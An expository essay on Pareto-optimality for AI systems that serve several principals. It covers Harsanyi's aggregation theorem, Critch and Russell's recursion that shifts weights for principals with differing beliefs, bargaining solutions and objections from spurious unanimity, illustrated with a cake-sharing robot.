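# Pareto constraints on an AI that serves several people, and the limit set by Sen's theorem

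## What it means for a shared AI to satisfy a Pareto constraint

An AI system that acts for several people or institutions needs a rule for what to do when their wishes conflict. Pareto constraints, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, are one family of such rules, and they are based on unanimity. One form forbids any course of action if another available one would be better for everyone. Another requires the AI to leave everyone at least as well off as they would have been otherwise. Neither form requires the AI's designers to decide whose interests matter more, which is much of the appeal for anyone hoping to build an AI that a family, a group of companies or two rival states could share.

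*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses a simple example in which Alice and Bob share a household robot. When a cake arrives, the robot will either give all of it to one of them or give each of them half. Alice and Bob are the robot's principals, meaning the people it acts for. A principal can also be an institution, and Critch and Russell ultimately have in mind two nations that share a powerful AI.

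A principal's utility is a number assigned to each outcome. Outcomes the principal likes better get higher numbers, scaled so that the principal prefers whichever of two gambles has the higher average utility. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. The robot's policy specifies what it does after every possible sequence of observations. A prior is the set of probabilities that a principal assigns before the robot observes anything. A principal's prior and utility together determine their expected utility for each policy. A weight is the number that multiplies a principal's utility in a sum of the principals' utilities.

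### Two constraints under one name

A policy is Pareto-optimal when no available alternative is better for one principal without being worse for another. Checking this requires only the list of available policies and the principals' preferences. A Pareto improvement is a change from a stated baseline, such as a world without the AI, that makes at least one principal better off and none worse off, by their own preferences. Designers can require Pareto-optimal policies, Pareto improvements, or both, and people who discuss "Pareto" in AI do not always make clear which they mean.

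The cake example is enough to show how the two differ. Critch and Russell give no baseline, so suppose that without the robot, Alice and Bob fight over the cake, ruin much of it, and each end up with a slice worth 10. Suppose also that some of the robot's options are wasteful.

| What happens | Alice | Bob | Pareto-optimal? | Pareto improvement on having no robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot (baseline) | 10 | 10 | no | – |
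| Alice gets the whole cake | 30 | 0 | yes | no |
| Each gets half | 20 | 20 | yes | yes |
| Each gets a quarter, the rest goes in the bin | 12 | 12 | no | yes |
| The whole cake goes in the bin | 0 | 0 | no | no |

Giving Alice the whole cake is Pareto-optimal, because Bob can gain only at her expense, but it leaves Bob worse off than fighting for his share did. Giving each of them a quarter leaves both better off than the fight did, but it isn't Pareto-optimal, because both would be better off with half. So a policy can be Pareto-optimal without being a Pareto improvement, and vice versa. Whether a policy is an improvement also depends on the baseline. If Alice had bought the cake and would otherwise have eaten all of it, giving each of them half would leave her 10 worse off, so it would not be an improvement.

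### Weak and strong, before and after

Pareto-optimality has a weak and a strong version. The weak version rules out a policy only if some alternative is better for every principal. The strong version, which is the one defined above, also rules out a policy if some alternative is better for one principal and no worse for the others. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a machine learning paper on training with several objectives, uses the strong version, as do Critch and Russell. Suppose there is also a jar of olives, which Bob likes and Alice does not care about. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake and throws the olives away, no alternative makes both of them better off, because Alice already has the most she can get. The policy is therefore weakly Pareto-optimal, but it is not strongly Pareto-optimal, because the robot could have given Bob the olives without making Alice worse off.

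Whether a policy satisfies a Pareto constraint can also depend on when we judge it. We can use expected utility before the uncertainty is resolved (*ex ante*), or what each principal actually got afterwards (*ex post*). Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin for the whole cake. Before the toss, each principal has an expected utility of 15. That is better than the baseline of fighting, which was worth 10 to each, but it is not Pareto-optimal, because half the cake each is worth 20. After the toss, one principal has 30 and the other has 0. The loser is now worse off than under the baseline, but the outcome is Pareto-optimal, because nothing can help the loser without hurting the winner.

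Critch and Russell judge policies beforehand, using each principal's own prior. Commenters on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay about combining the preferences of all humanity, discussed whether that is good enough. (CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.) One thought it acceptable for some people to end up worse off, so long as nobody could tell in advance who they would be. Another replied that people would have to be unable to tell even after studying the AI's design closely. Otherwise they would have a reason to investigate the system and to try to shut it down if they found they would end up worse off.

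### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that unanimity has a very specific consequence. If the principals share the same beliefs, an AI with a Pareto-optimal policy acts as though it were maximising one quantity, namely the sum of the principals' utilities, each multiplied by a fixed weight. For principals 1 to n there are weights w₁ to wₙ, none negative and not all zero, such that the policy π maximises

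E[ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ | π ]

Here Uᵢ is the utility of principal i, and E is the expected value, by the shared probabilities, when the AI follows π.

Half of the reasoning is to show that, when all the weights are positive, a policy π with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. If some other policy were better for one principal and no worse for the rest, its sum would be higher than π's, which is impossible.

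Critch and Russell show the other half geometrically for two principals. Each policy is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The robot may also choose at random between two policies at the outset, which yields every point on the straight line between them, so the points form a convex shape. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of that shape. A straight line can be drawn through that point with the whole shape on one side of it, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

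In the cake example, Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and giving each of them half scores 20 whatever r is. The robot therefore gives Alice the cake if r is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if r is below one third, and cuts it in half if r is between one third and two thirds.

If Bob's weight is zero, the weighted sum is the same whether he gets the olives or they are thrown away, so a robot that maximises it may choose a policy that is only weakly Pareto-optimal. Critch and Russell define Pareto-optimality in the strong sense but allow zero weights in their equivalence, which is a small slip. Positive weights remove the problem, and a proof in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) relies on this.

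The ruler argument works even if Alice and Bob compute their expected utilities from different priors, but shared beliefs let the robot update on what it observes and keep maximising the same sum with the same weights. It generally cannot do this when their beliefs differ. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes the assumption of shared beliefs as a caveat to Harsanyi's theorem, and Critch and Russell drop this assumption in their theorem for principals with different beliefs.

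Harsanyi reached the result differently, by assuming that a social planner and every individual obey the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which are consistency conditions on choices among gambles. Anyone who obeys them acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Harsanyi then required the planner to be indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. This forces the planner's utility to be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, but some weights could be negative. To make them positive, we must also assume that the planner sides with any individual who has a preference when nobody objects, which *Measure of Morality* (2025) lists as a separate premise. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a planner who violates unanimity only slightly still comes close to maximising a weighted sum.

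### The case for requiring Pareto-optimality

The basic argument for a Pareto constraint is that violating it is wasteful. A robot that cuts quarter slices and bins the rest destroys something that both its principals want, and nobody gains by it. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that there is something absurd in saying that a group does not prefer A to B when every member does. Its author adds in the comments that if an AI sometimes acts against a unanimous preference, it is hard to see who would reject an extra rule making it pick an option that is best for everybody.

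This seems right, but it needs a premise about who counts. A policy can be Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob and dreadful for their neighbours, who are not among the principals. It also needs principals whose preferences are definite enough to compare any two policies. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that people's preferences are this definite. Even one person can find some options incomparable, and if Alice cannot rank two policies, there may be no fact about whether switching between them makes her worse off. One commenter on the CEV essay expects the AI to work out first what rational preferences people would have on reflection. That may help, but the same difficulty then arises in working out those preferences.

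Harsanyi needs the premise that the AI itself obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to get one set of weights for all choices, but the objection to waste does not depend on it.

Critch and Russell offer a more practical argument. Principals can each get a system of their own, so they will share one only if it is attractive enough, and a shared AI that wastes gains is less attractive. Critch and Russell's examples include office software that a team controls jointly and a security system that several companies or nations run together. In the case they care about most, two nations that cannot agree on a policy for a joint AI build separate ones, race each other, and leave themselves less time to make either system safe.

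However, this argument supports Pareto-optimality only indirectly. Whether Bob joins depends on how he would fare compared with having his own robot, so a Pareto-optimal policy that gives Alice every cake will not attract him. The argument supports policies that improve on separate ownership, and Pareto-optimality helps only because avoiding waste leaves more to share.

### What the constraint leaves open

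There are usually many Pareto-optimal policies, and the constraint does not rank them. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study an AI agent that acts for principals with different degrees of patience. In their example two hotel owners, again called Alice and Bob, each earn 3 million dollars a year. They can expand the hotel at a one-time cost of 1 million each and earn 6 million each from the next year on. Alice values money a year away at two thirds of its present value, and Bob values it at one third. Alice would expand at once, and Bob never would. Each year of delay leaves Alice worse off and Bob better off, so every waiting time is Pareto-optimal. With equal weights the agent waits two years. Tripling Alice's weight makes it expand immediately, and tripling Bob's makes it wait three years.

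So the outcome depends on the weights, which Harsanyi does not identify, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) remark in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. He argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial chooser should imagine having the same chance of being each person. But "equal" means little until someone fixes the units of utility. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged, yet it affects the sum as much as multiplying her weight by ten. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that comparing one person's utility with another's requires a moral justification that utility theory cannot supply.

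Peitler and Schlag propose to fix the units by scoring each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, then adding up the scores. Their opening example, taken from Pearce, suggests how much the result still depends on which outcomes the scale covers. Four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each under option x and 1,000 each under option y. A fifth child, who has a fatal illness, dies under x and is cured under y. Both options are Pareto-optimal. If the scale covers only x and y, the four children each score 1 under x and 0 under y, and x wins by four to one. If the scale also covers conceivable outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to a child's score, and y wins. Peitler and Schlag derive both scales from plausible axioms, and each derivation gives up a different one of Arrow's conditions on group choice.

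The CEV essay warns against adding a term for equality to the AI's objective. Suppose the robot maximizes the sum of its principals' utilities minus twice the gap between them. It then chooses 20 for each principal (a score of 40) over 21 for Alice and 30 for Bob (a score of 33), although both principals prefer the second. The warning is sound against that kind of term, but it does not apply to a designer who uses fairness only to choose among Pareto-optimal policies, for instance by taking the one with the most equal expected utilities.

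An AI that does so gives up consistency in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense, as a commenter on the essay shows with an example. One agent gets a utility of 1 if 90 percent of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise. Another feels the same about staples. Left to themselves they fight, and each has a 30 percent chance of winning. A fair coin toss would give each an expected utility of 0.5 instead of 0.3. Yet no weighted sum favours the toss. With unequal weights the AI favours the agent with more weight, and with equal weights it is indifferent between paperclips, staples and the coin. In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky is credited with a way round this, which is to toss the coin first and build the AI to suit the result. A later reply grants that this technically works but calls it unsatisfying, because the finished AI would not embody the two agents' joint preferences.

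OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, doesn't use weights. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. When two instructions have equal rank, the later one wins, a rule that thezvi finds still in place in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. This rule suits one person who changes their mind better than it suits Alice and Bob sharing a keyboard, because whoever typed last would get the cake. A strict ranking of the parties' complete preferences would be Pareto-optimal but lopsided, since the AI would do the best it could for the top party and use the next party's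 wishes only to break ties. But the Spec ranks instructions, which reveal only part of what people want.

So far Alice and Bob have cared only about their own cake. A nosy preference is a preference about what happens in another person's life. Alice may want Bob to go without cake for the sake of his health, or because she enjoys watching him go without. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that Harsanyi's theorem applies most intuitively to preferences about one's own welfare, but the definitions above allow nosy preferences too. Under a Pareto constraint, these count like any others, so if Alice dislikes Bob having dessert, giving him some may not be a Pareto improvement, even if it leaves her no worse off in any other way. Nosy preferences also create the conflict between unanimity and individual rights that Amartya Sen proved.

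## Critch and Russell's theorem for principals with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the principals agree about the facts, but people who share an AI often won't. Two governments that run a system together, for example, may want different things from it and also expect different things to happen once they switch it on. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal AI then can't give fixed weights to the principals' wishes. With each observation, it has to shift weight towards whichever principal gave the higher probability to what it has seen.

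### A bet on the colour of a cake

Alice, Bob and their robot are again waiting for a cake. To each person, no cake is still worth 0, half a cake 20 and a whole one 30. The cake will be either red or green. Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green, but neither cares which colour it is. The robot will see the cake before it decides who gets what.

If the robot cuts the cake in half whatever its colour, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 by her own probabilities, and Bob also expects 27 by his. Both therefore prefer this policy, which is a bet with cake as the stake. The colour matters to the robot only because Alice and Bob disagree about it. Critch and Russell compare this with a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born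 in 1958 or 1959. The year may have no practical importance to either bettor, but whoever holds the money needs to know it to pay the winner.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. As before, its choice depends only on Alice's weight r and changes at one third and two thirds, so the colour of the cake can matter only when r is exactly one of those values. When r is one third, halving the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, and the robot could use the colour to break the tie. But Alice would then never get more than half the cake, so she could expect at most 20. The same is true of Bob when r is two thirds. Whatever the fixed weight, at least one of them does worse than under the bet.

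The bet is attractive only if Alice and Bob disagree strongly. If each is 60 percent sure, the bet is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each, and both would rather split the cake. At 70 percent the bet is worth 21, and both prefer it. With equal starting weights, the bet is optimal only when each is more than two thirds confident, because half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one. The utilities already include Alice's and Bob's dislike of risk. If they disliked risk more, so that half a cake was worth 28, they would turn down the bet even at 90 percent.

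### The model and its assumptions

Critch and Russell describe each principal's outlook as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. At each step, the world is in a state that the agent cannot see directly. The agent gets an observation that depends on the state, then takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The cake example has just one observation (the colour) and one action (the division).

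Alice's POMDP contains both her beliefs and her wishes. It specifies the states she thinks possible, her probabilities for how the world starts, how actions change it and what the robot will observe in each state, and her utility for each complete sequence of states. Bob has his own POMDP. The two must have the same available actions, possible observations and number of steps, because otherwise one policy could not serve both. Everything else may differ, including the list of possible states.

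The robot remembers everything it has seen and done. Each principal uses their own POMDP to calculate the expected utility of the robot's policy. Whether the policy is Pareto-optimal depends only on these expected utilities, not on how the world actually works.

The most demanding assumption is that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's priors, yet still disagree. Each knows the policy and the other's priors, knows that the other knows them, and so on. If Alice suspected that Bob had peeked into the box, his confidence in green would be evidence for her, and she would revise her own 90 percent before agreeing to any bet. Critch and Russell assume that the principals have already made all such revisions when they choose the policy. The algebra works for any pair of priors, so the proof does not need this assumption, but without it the principals might change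 their priors after hearing each other out.

A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann rules out such a standing disagreement between rational people who began with the same prior, so Alice and Bob must have begun with different ones. In an interview with Filan (2020) for the podcast AXRP, Critch defended the assumption of different priors because people differ in their genes and cultures and grow up without meeting most of the people they will later disagree with. But Critch doubted that people ever have full common knowledge of a disagreement. Two people might argue about whether the public needs privacy from AI systems, narrow the dispute to a prediction about whether people without it would be distressed, and never notice that they meant different things by "distressed". Critch put common knowledge in real life at about 0.3 on a scale where Aumann's theorem requires 1. Critch was discussing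 Aumann's assumptions, but the same doubt applies to Critch and Russell's theorem, which also requires common knowledge.

Another shortcoming Critch mentioned in the same interview is that the model's principals change their minds only when they observe something, whereas real people also do so by thinking.

### Deriving the theorem

The proof starts from the same picture as Harsanyi's theorem, except that each axis now shows one principal's expected utility by that principal's own prior. The geometry is unaffected, so for some weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and adding up to 1, a Pareto-optimal policy π maximises

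w₁E₁[ U₁ | π ] + w₂E₂[ U₂ | π ]

Here E₁ is the expected value under Alice's probabilities and E₂ is the same under Bob's. The weights are fixed, and with equal weights the bet scores 27 and splitting the cake scores 20. But the formula compares whole policies in advance, so the robot still needs a rule for what to do when it sees a red cake.

To find one, Critch and Russell merge the two decision problems into a single imaginary one. It starts with the toss of a weighted coin, which comes up "Alice" with probability w₁ and "Bob" with probability w₂. The world then works the way the named person believes it does, and the robot's score is that person's utility. The robot never sees the coin. A policy's expected score in this problem is the weighted sum above, so finding a Pareto-optimal policy for two people reduces to finding the best policy for this single problem.

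The solution to problems of that kind is well known. By a principle of the mathematician Richard Bellman, an optimal policy takes, after every possible history, the action with the highest expected score given that history, on the understanding that it will go on choosing optimally afterwards. The history is also evidence about the coin. A red cake is nine times as likely if the coin came up "Alice" as if it came up "Bob". By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came up "Alice" is proportional to w₁ multiplied by the probability that Alice's prior gave to the observations so far. With this substitution, Bellman's principle becomes the theorem. After a history h, in which the robot took actions a and made observations o, it must choose the action α that maximises

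w₁ · P₁( o | do a ) · E₁[ U₁ | h, α ] + w₂ · P₂( o | do a ) · E₂[ U₂ | h, α ]

P₁(o | do a) is the probability Alice's prior gave to those observations if the robot took those actions. The word "do" marks the actions as given, so Alice gets no credit for predicting what the robot would do. E₁[U₁ | h, α] is the utility Alice expects, given the history, if the robot does α now and then follows the rest of the policy. The formula is a recursion because the later steps of the policy have to satisfy it too, so we work backwards from the last step.

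Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving the cake to Alice scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, halving it scores 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. So Alice gets the cake, as the bet requires.

The robot therefore judges an action's value to Alice by Alice's beliefs and its value to Bob by Bob's, updating each set of beliefs on what it has observed but never merging them. It also multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to those observations. Repeated small disagreements can therefore change the weights quickly. If Alice assigns a probability of 60 percent to each of ten observations and Bob assigns 40 percent, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1.5 with each observation, or about 58 after all ten.

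Different starting weights produce different bets. Applying the recursion to the cake gives all the possibilities:

| Alice's starting weight | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | Alice gets it | Alice gets it | 30 | 0 |
| 0.82 to 0.95 | Alice gets it | half each | 29 | 18 |
| 0.18 to 0.82 | Alice gets it | Bob gets it | 27 | 27 |
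| 0.05 to 0.18 | half each | Bob gets it | 18 | 29 |
| below 0.05 | Bob gets it | Bob gets it | 0 | 30 |

The table doesn't include the policy of halving the cake whatever its colour, because both principals prefer the full bet. The ranges are also wide, so a principal's weight can change a good deal without affecting what the robot does, but a small change past the end of a range switches it to a different policy.

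Harsanyi's theorem is the special case in which Alice and Bob have the same beliefs. They then give the same probability to every observation, so both weights are multiplied by the same number. This doesn't change which action scores highest, so the robot can keep its initial weights.

*Complete Class*, an online essay on the foundations of decision theory, compares the theorem with futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that citizens vote on what they want and bet on how to get it. Under futarchy, people who bet badly lose money but keep an equal vote on values, whereas under the recursion they lose voting weight. The essay's author finds this rather harsh as a system of government, though rational principals would accept it.

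### Three versions, and the case of a zero weight

Critch (2017) proved the recursion in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* in January of that year. Stuart Russell joined as a coauthor for the October 2017 version. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) added an experiment and presented a third version at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, titled *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. The cake example uses the same numbers in all three versions, but in the first and third, Alice and Bob agree about the cake and disagree about the tint it will have in the robot's sensors.

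The papers also define Pareto-optimality differently, and this difference is more serious because Critch and Russell's mistake about zero weights affects the recursion too. All three papers state that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it satisfies the recursion for some weights, and all three allow a weight to be zero. The statement is correct for Critch, and for Desai and colleagues, because they use the weak definition, which rules out a policy only if an alternative is better for both principals. Critch and Russell use the strong definition, under which half of the statement fails.

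The example shows this if we change it so that Alice is certain the cake will be red and has all the weight. If the cake turns out to be green, both terms of the recursion are zero, Alice's because she gave green no chance and Bob's because he has no weight. Every action then scores the same, so a robot that always gives Alice the cake satisfies the recursion. But its policy is not Pareto-optimal in the strong sense, because promising Bob the cake if it is green would raise his expected utility from 0 to 27 without lowering Alice's, as judged by her own beliefs.

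Requiring every weight to be positive solves the problem, as it does for Harsanyi's theorem. In the example, Bob gets the green cake as soon as he has any weight. The requirement also excludes no strongly Pareto-optimal policy. With finitely many actions, observations and steps, the convex shape has flat sides and corners, and every strongly Pareto-optimal point on such a shape maximises the sum for some set of positive weights. So if "not negative" is changed to "positive" in the theorem, the policies that meet its condition are exactly the strongly Pareto-optimal ones.

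Critch told Filan that the theorem is easy linear algebra and that the only special thing about it was "bothering to think about it". He said that people who study disagreement had mostly looked at fixed moments, and people who study sequences of decisions had not asked what happens when the decision-maker's principals disagree.

Economists had come close to this theorem. In the 1950s Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman conjectured that markets move wealth to traders with more realistic beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied Pareto-optimal ways of sharing consumption among people who disagree about the future. They proved that only people's beliefs and patience determine whose share vanishes in the long run. As QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* explains, the result rests on a likelihood ratio, which is the probability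 one person gave to events divided by the probability another gave to them. The same ratio determines how the weights shift in the recursion. Neither Critch and Russell nor Desai and colleagues cite Blume and Easley. The recursion adds a rule for an agent whose own actions affect what it will observe next, and it covers any kind of utility, not just consumption.

### Making a shared AI worth sharing

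All three papers aim to make sharing an AI more attractive than racing to build separate ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked, announced the result in *New paper*. The announcement argues that developers already have a strong reason to cooperate, because the gap between an AI with one group's values and an AI with another's is small compared with the gap between either of these and an AI that nobody has managed to align. But developers disagree about how hard alignment is, so some see less reason to cooperate than others. MIRI hoped that formal ways of settling disagreements would make the benefits of cooperation easier to see.

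Critch explained to Filan how Pareto-optimality helps keep parties in an agreement. Each party to a negotiation has a BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, which is what they get if the talks fail. A mediator doesn't know exactly how much each party's BATNA is worth. The better the plan is for each party, the more likely it is to beat their BATNA, so a plan that wastes possible gains needlessly raises the risk that someone walks away. In the cake example, if Alice and Bob could each expect 25 from a robot of their own, neither would share a robot that always cuts the cake in half, but both would share one that bets.

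This is a good argument for taking beliefs into account when two parties negotiate, but it relies on what they expect before the robot sees the cake, and afterwards one of them has nothing. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the benefits depend on the principals being willing to uphold a contract after its implicit bets are settled. Critch also told Filan that the theorem describes what Pareto-optimality requires and is not a recommendation. It doesn't settle whether anyone ought to honour such bets.

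### The experiment on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested when the losing side would notice that it was losing. They used FrozenLake, a simulated grid world in which an agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal. In their version, Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1, and Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2. Principal 1 believes that every move works as intended. Principal 2 believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The agent always sees where it is. The researchers computed its policy in advance with point-based value iteration, an approximate method, using 331 possible settings of the weights.

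They first put the agent on a lake where every move succeeds. It headed towards goal 2, in the top right corner. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves, and it turned down towards goal 1. Principal 2 had given each move a 0.8 probability of success, and so had given eight successes in a row a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. Principal 1 had given them a probability of 1. Principal 1's weight relative to principal 2's had therefore grown about sixfold.

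The researchers then used the same policy on a slippery lake. The first move failed, which principal 1 had considered impossible, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Nothing could have restored the weight after that, because zero multiplied by any probability is zero.

To estimate the reward the losing principal would expect, the researchers ran 100 simulations from each situation the agent had passed through, set in the world that principal believed in. On the reliable lake, principal 2 expected a high reward until the agent turned at frame 9, when the expected reward dropped sharply. On the slippery lake, principal 1's expected reward fell steeply after the first move.

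Desai and colleagues ran this test because they worried that a losing principal might be tempted to stop cooperating. The test shows when the temptation would arise, but the principals in the simulation cannot leave, take back control or renegotiate, so it provides no evidence about whether the arrangement would last. The shift in the weights was also expected, since the researchers built the agent to follow the recursion.

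NIPS (2018) published three anonymous referees' reports on the paper. One referee called the work "conceptually genius" in a sense but doubted that it was practical. This referee argued that people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them, and that they may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough for the mechanism to work. Another wanted more experiments, in particular one where the agent cannot see everything, since the theory is about such cases. The remaining referee objected to "reinforcement learning" in the title, because that term describes an agent that learns from rewards by trial and error, whereas this agent computes everything from models it has from the start. Two referees complained that the proofs were only in the supplement.

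These criticisms leave the theorem intact. The most important is the one about stating beliefs, because a principal can gain by lying about them. The referee who disliked the title thought that the mechanism at least removes this problem, since principals gain by supplying a model that predicts well, but the cake example shows otherwise. Suppose Alice and Bob both believe that the cake is 90 percent likely to be red, and they have equal weights. If both are honest, the robot always cuts the cake in half, and each gets 20. Now suppose Bob claims that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.45 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob, and the robot still cuts it in half. If it is green, they become 0.05 and 0.25, and Bob gets it all. By his real beliefs, Bob now expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21, while Alice expects 18. She loses her half when the cake is green and gets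 nothing extra when it is red. The common-knowledge assumption rules this out, because Alice would know what Bob really believes, but a real system would have to ask him.

### Open problems and later work

Critch lists honest reporting among six problems that a satisfactory framework for negotiation would have to solve. Another is how to trade information. If Bob has seen something that Alice has not, she might give up some of her weight in exchange for hearing about it, but nobody has worked out how to organise such a trade. The AI would also have to learn people's priors and utilities, which they cannot simply write down. And the model assumes a sharp boundary between the AI and its surroundings, which is unrealistic if others can copy or simulate the AI.

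The two problems Critch considered easiest are about the starting weights. The recursion works with any weights, including a weight of zero for Bob, so it does not guarantee that each principal does better than their BATNA. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates ideas from game theory into reinforcement learning, notes that designers of systems with several objectives usually leave this fallback implicit. Three standard solutions from bargaining theory use the fallback in different ways. John Nash's solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain they could have had. The egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain.

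The choice of bargaining solution can matter a great deal. Suppose Alice could expect a utility of 25 without the shared robot and Bob 10, and that, as in the original example, they hold opposed beliefs about the cake's colour. Nash's solution gives Alice an expected utility of about 27.9 and Bob about 23.0, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 28.1 and 22.1. The egalitarian solution gives them about 29.2 and 14.2, because it requires both to gain equally.

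None of these pairs appears in the table of bets, and the recursion alone cannot reach them reliably. To get Nash's solution, the robot has to choose at random, before it sees the cake, between the full bet (with probability 5/9) and the policy that halves a green cake (with probability 4/9). Only one starting weight allows this, 9/11 for Alice. At that weight, both policies and every mixture of them score the same, so a robot that only follows the recursion might choose any of them. Critch suggests changing the principals' utilities very slightly, so that the flat side of the convex shape curves and each weight has a single best point.

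Few people have taken up these problems. Critch told Filan in 2020 that individual researchers had shown interest but not much further work had followed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Critch and Russell mainly for the observation that Harsanyi's theorem needs shared beliefs, and criticise the whole project of aggregating preferences. Work from 2025 and 2026 deals with some of the same questions but does not build on the recursion.

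The most closely related work is *Geometric UDT*, an online essay from November 2025 about an AI that is unsure what humans value. Competing hypotheses about human values take the place of the principals. In the essay's example, humans value either rainbows or puppies, with even odds, and the AI will soon be able to find out which. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. An AI that chooses its whole policy in advance will normally plan to find out and then make whichever one humans value, which has an expected value of 95.

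But suppose each hypothesis also assigns value to what the AI would have done in the world where the other hypothesis is true. The essay calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Making rainbows in both worlds now has an expected value of 100, against 95 for making the right thing in each. The AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies. One commenter thought this was correct, because under either hypothesis it doesn't matter which world is the real one, and rainbows take fewer resources to make.

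The essay proposes Nash bargaining between the hypotheses instead. The fallback is what an AI that simply updated on the evidence would do, and the AI maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that. In the example no trade would benefit both, so the AI keeps to the fallback and makes whatever humans turn out to value. The resulting policy is still Pareto-optimal and still maximises a weighted sum, but bargaining determines the weights, so no hypothesis can end up with nothing merely because another promises slightly more. The method has trouble when two hypotheses want exactly opposite things, because one can gain only if the other loses. Any policy under which no hypothesis loses then gives a product of zero, so the AI has no reason to prefer a policy that would help all the remaining hypotheses over one that would help nobody.

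## Whether agreement based on opposed beliefs should count

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet on the cake's colour to half a cake each, so a Pareto-optimal robot cannot cut every cake in half. But anyone who assigns a single probability to a red cake must conclude that the bet is worse than half a cake for at least one of them. If that probability is p, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob, while half a cake is worth 20 to each. Alice does better with the bet only if p is above two thirds, and Bob only if p is below one third. The bet's total value is also 30 whatever p is, compared with 40 for two halves.

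Critch and Russell's case against fixed weights depends on counting such bets as improvements. Several economists and philosophers think these bets should not count.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Spurious unanimity occurs when people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) illustrates it with a bridge. A poor, traditional country, L, borders a fast-modernising country, T. An international organisation will pay for a bridge between them if the people of L agree. One group in L wants the bridge because it expects an influx of goods, people and techniques to end the old way of life. The others want to keep the old way of life. They support the bridge because they expect T's businesses to ignore such a small country, so that the bridge will only make life a little more convenient. Everyone in L wants the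 bridge, but Mongin holds that this gives the organisation no case for building it.

He argues that a planner needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and that a bare preference is not a reason. People may want a bridge without having thought about what it will do to trade, so the planner has to look at why they want it. The planner can adopt their reasons if they agree, but would have to take sides if they conflict, and the Pareto principle gives no guidance on how to do that. The conflict doesn't count against the bridge either, so whether to build it remains an open question.

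*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker example, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths. Each puts his own chance at 85 percent or more. The paper argues that their agreement does not justify the duel, but it does not argue that anyone should stop it.

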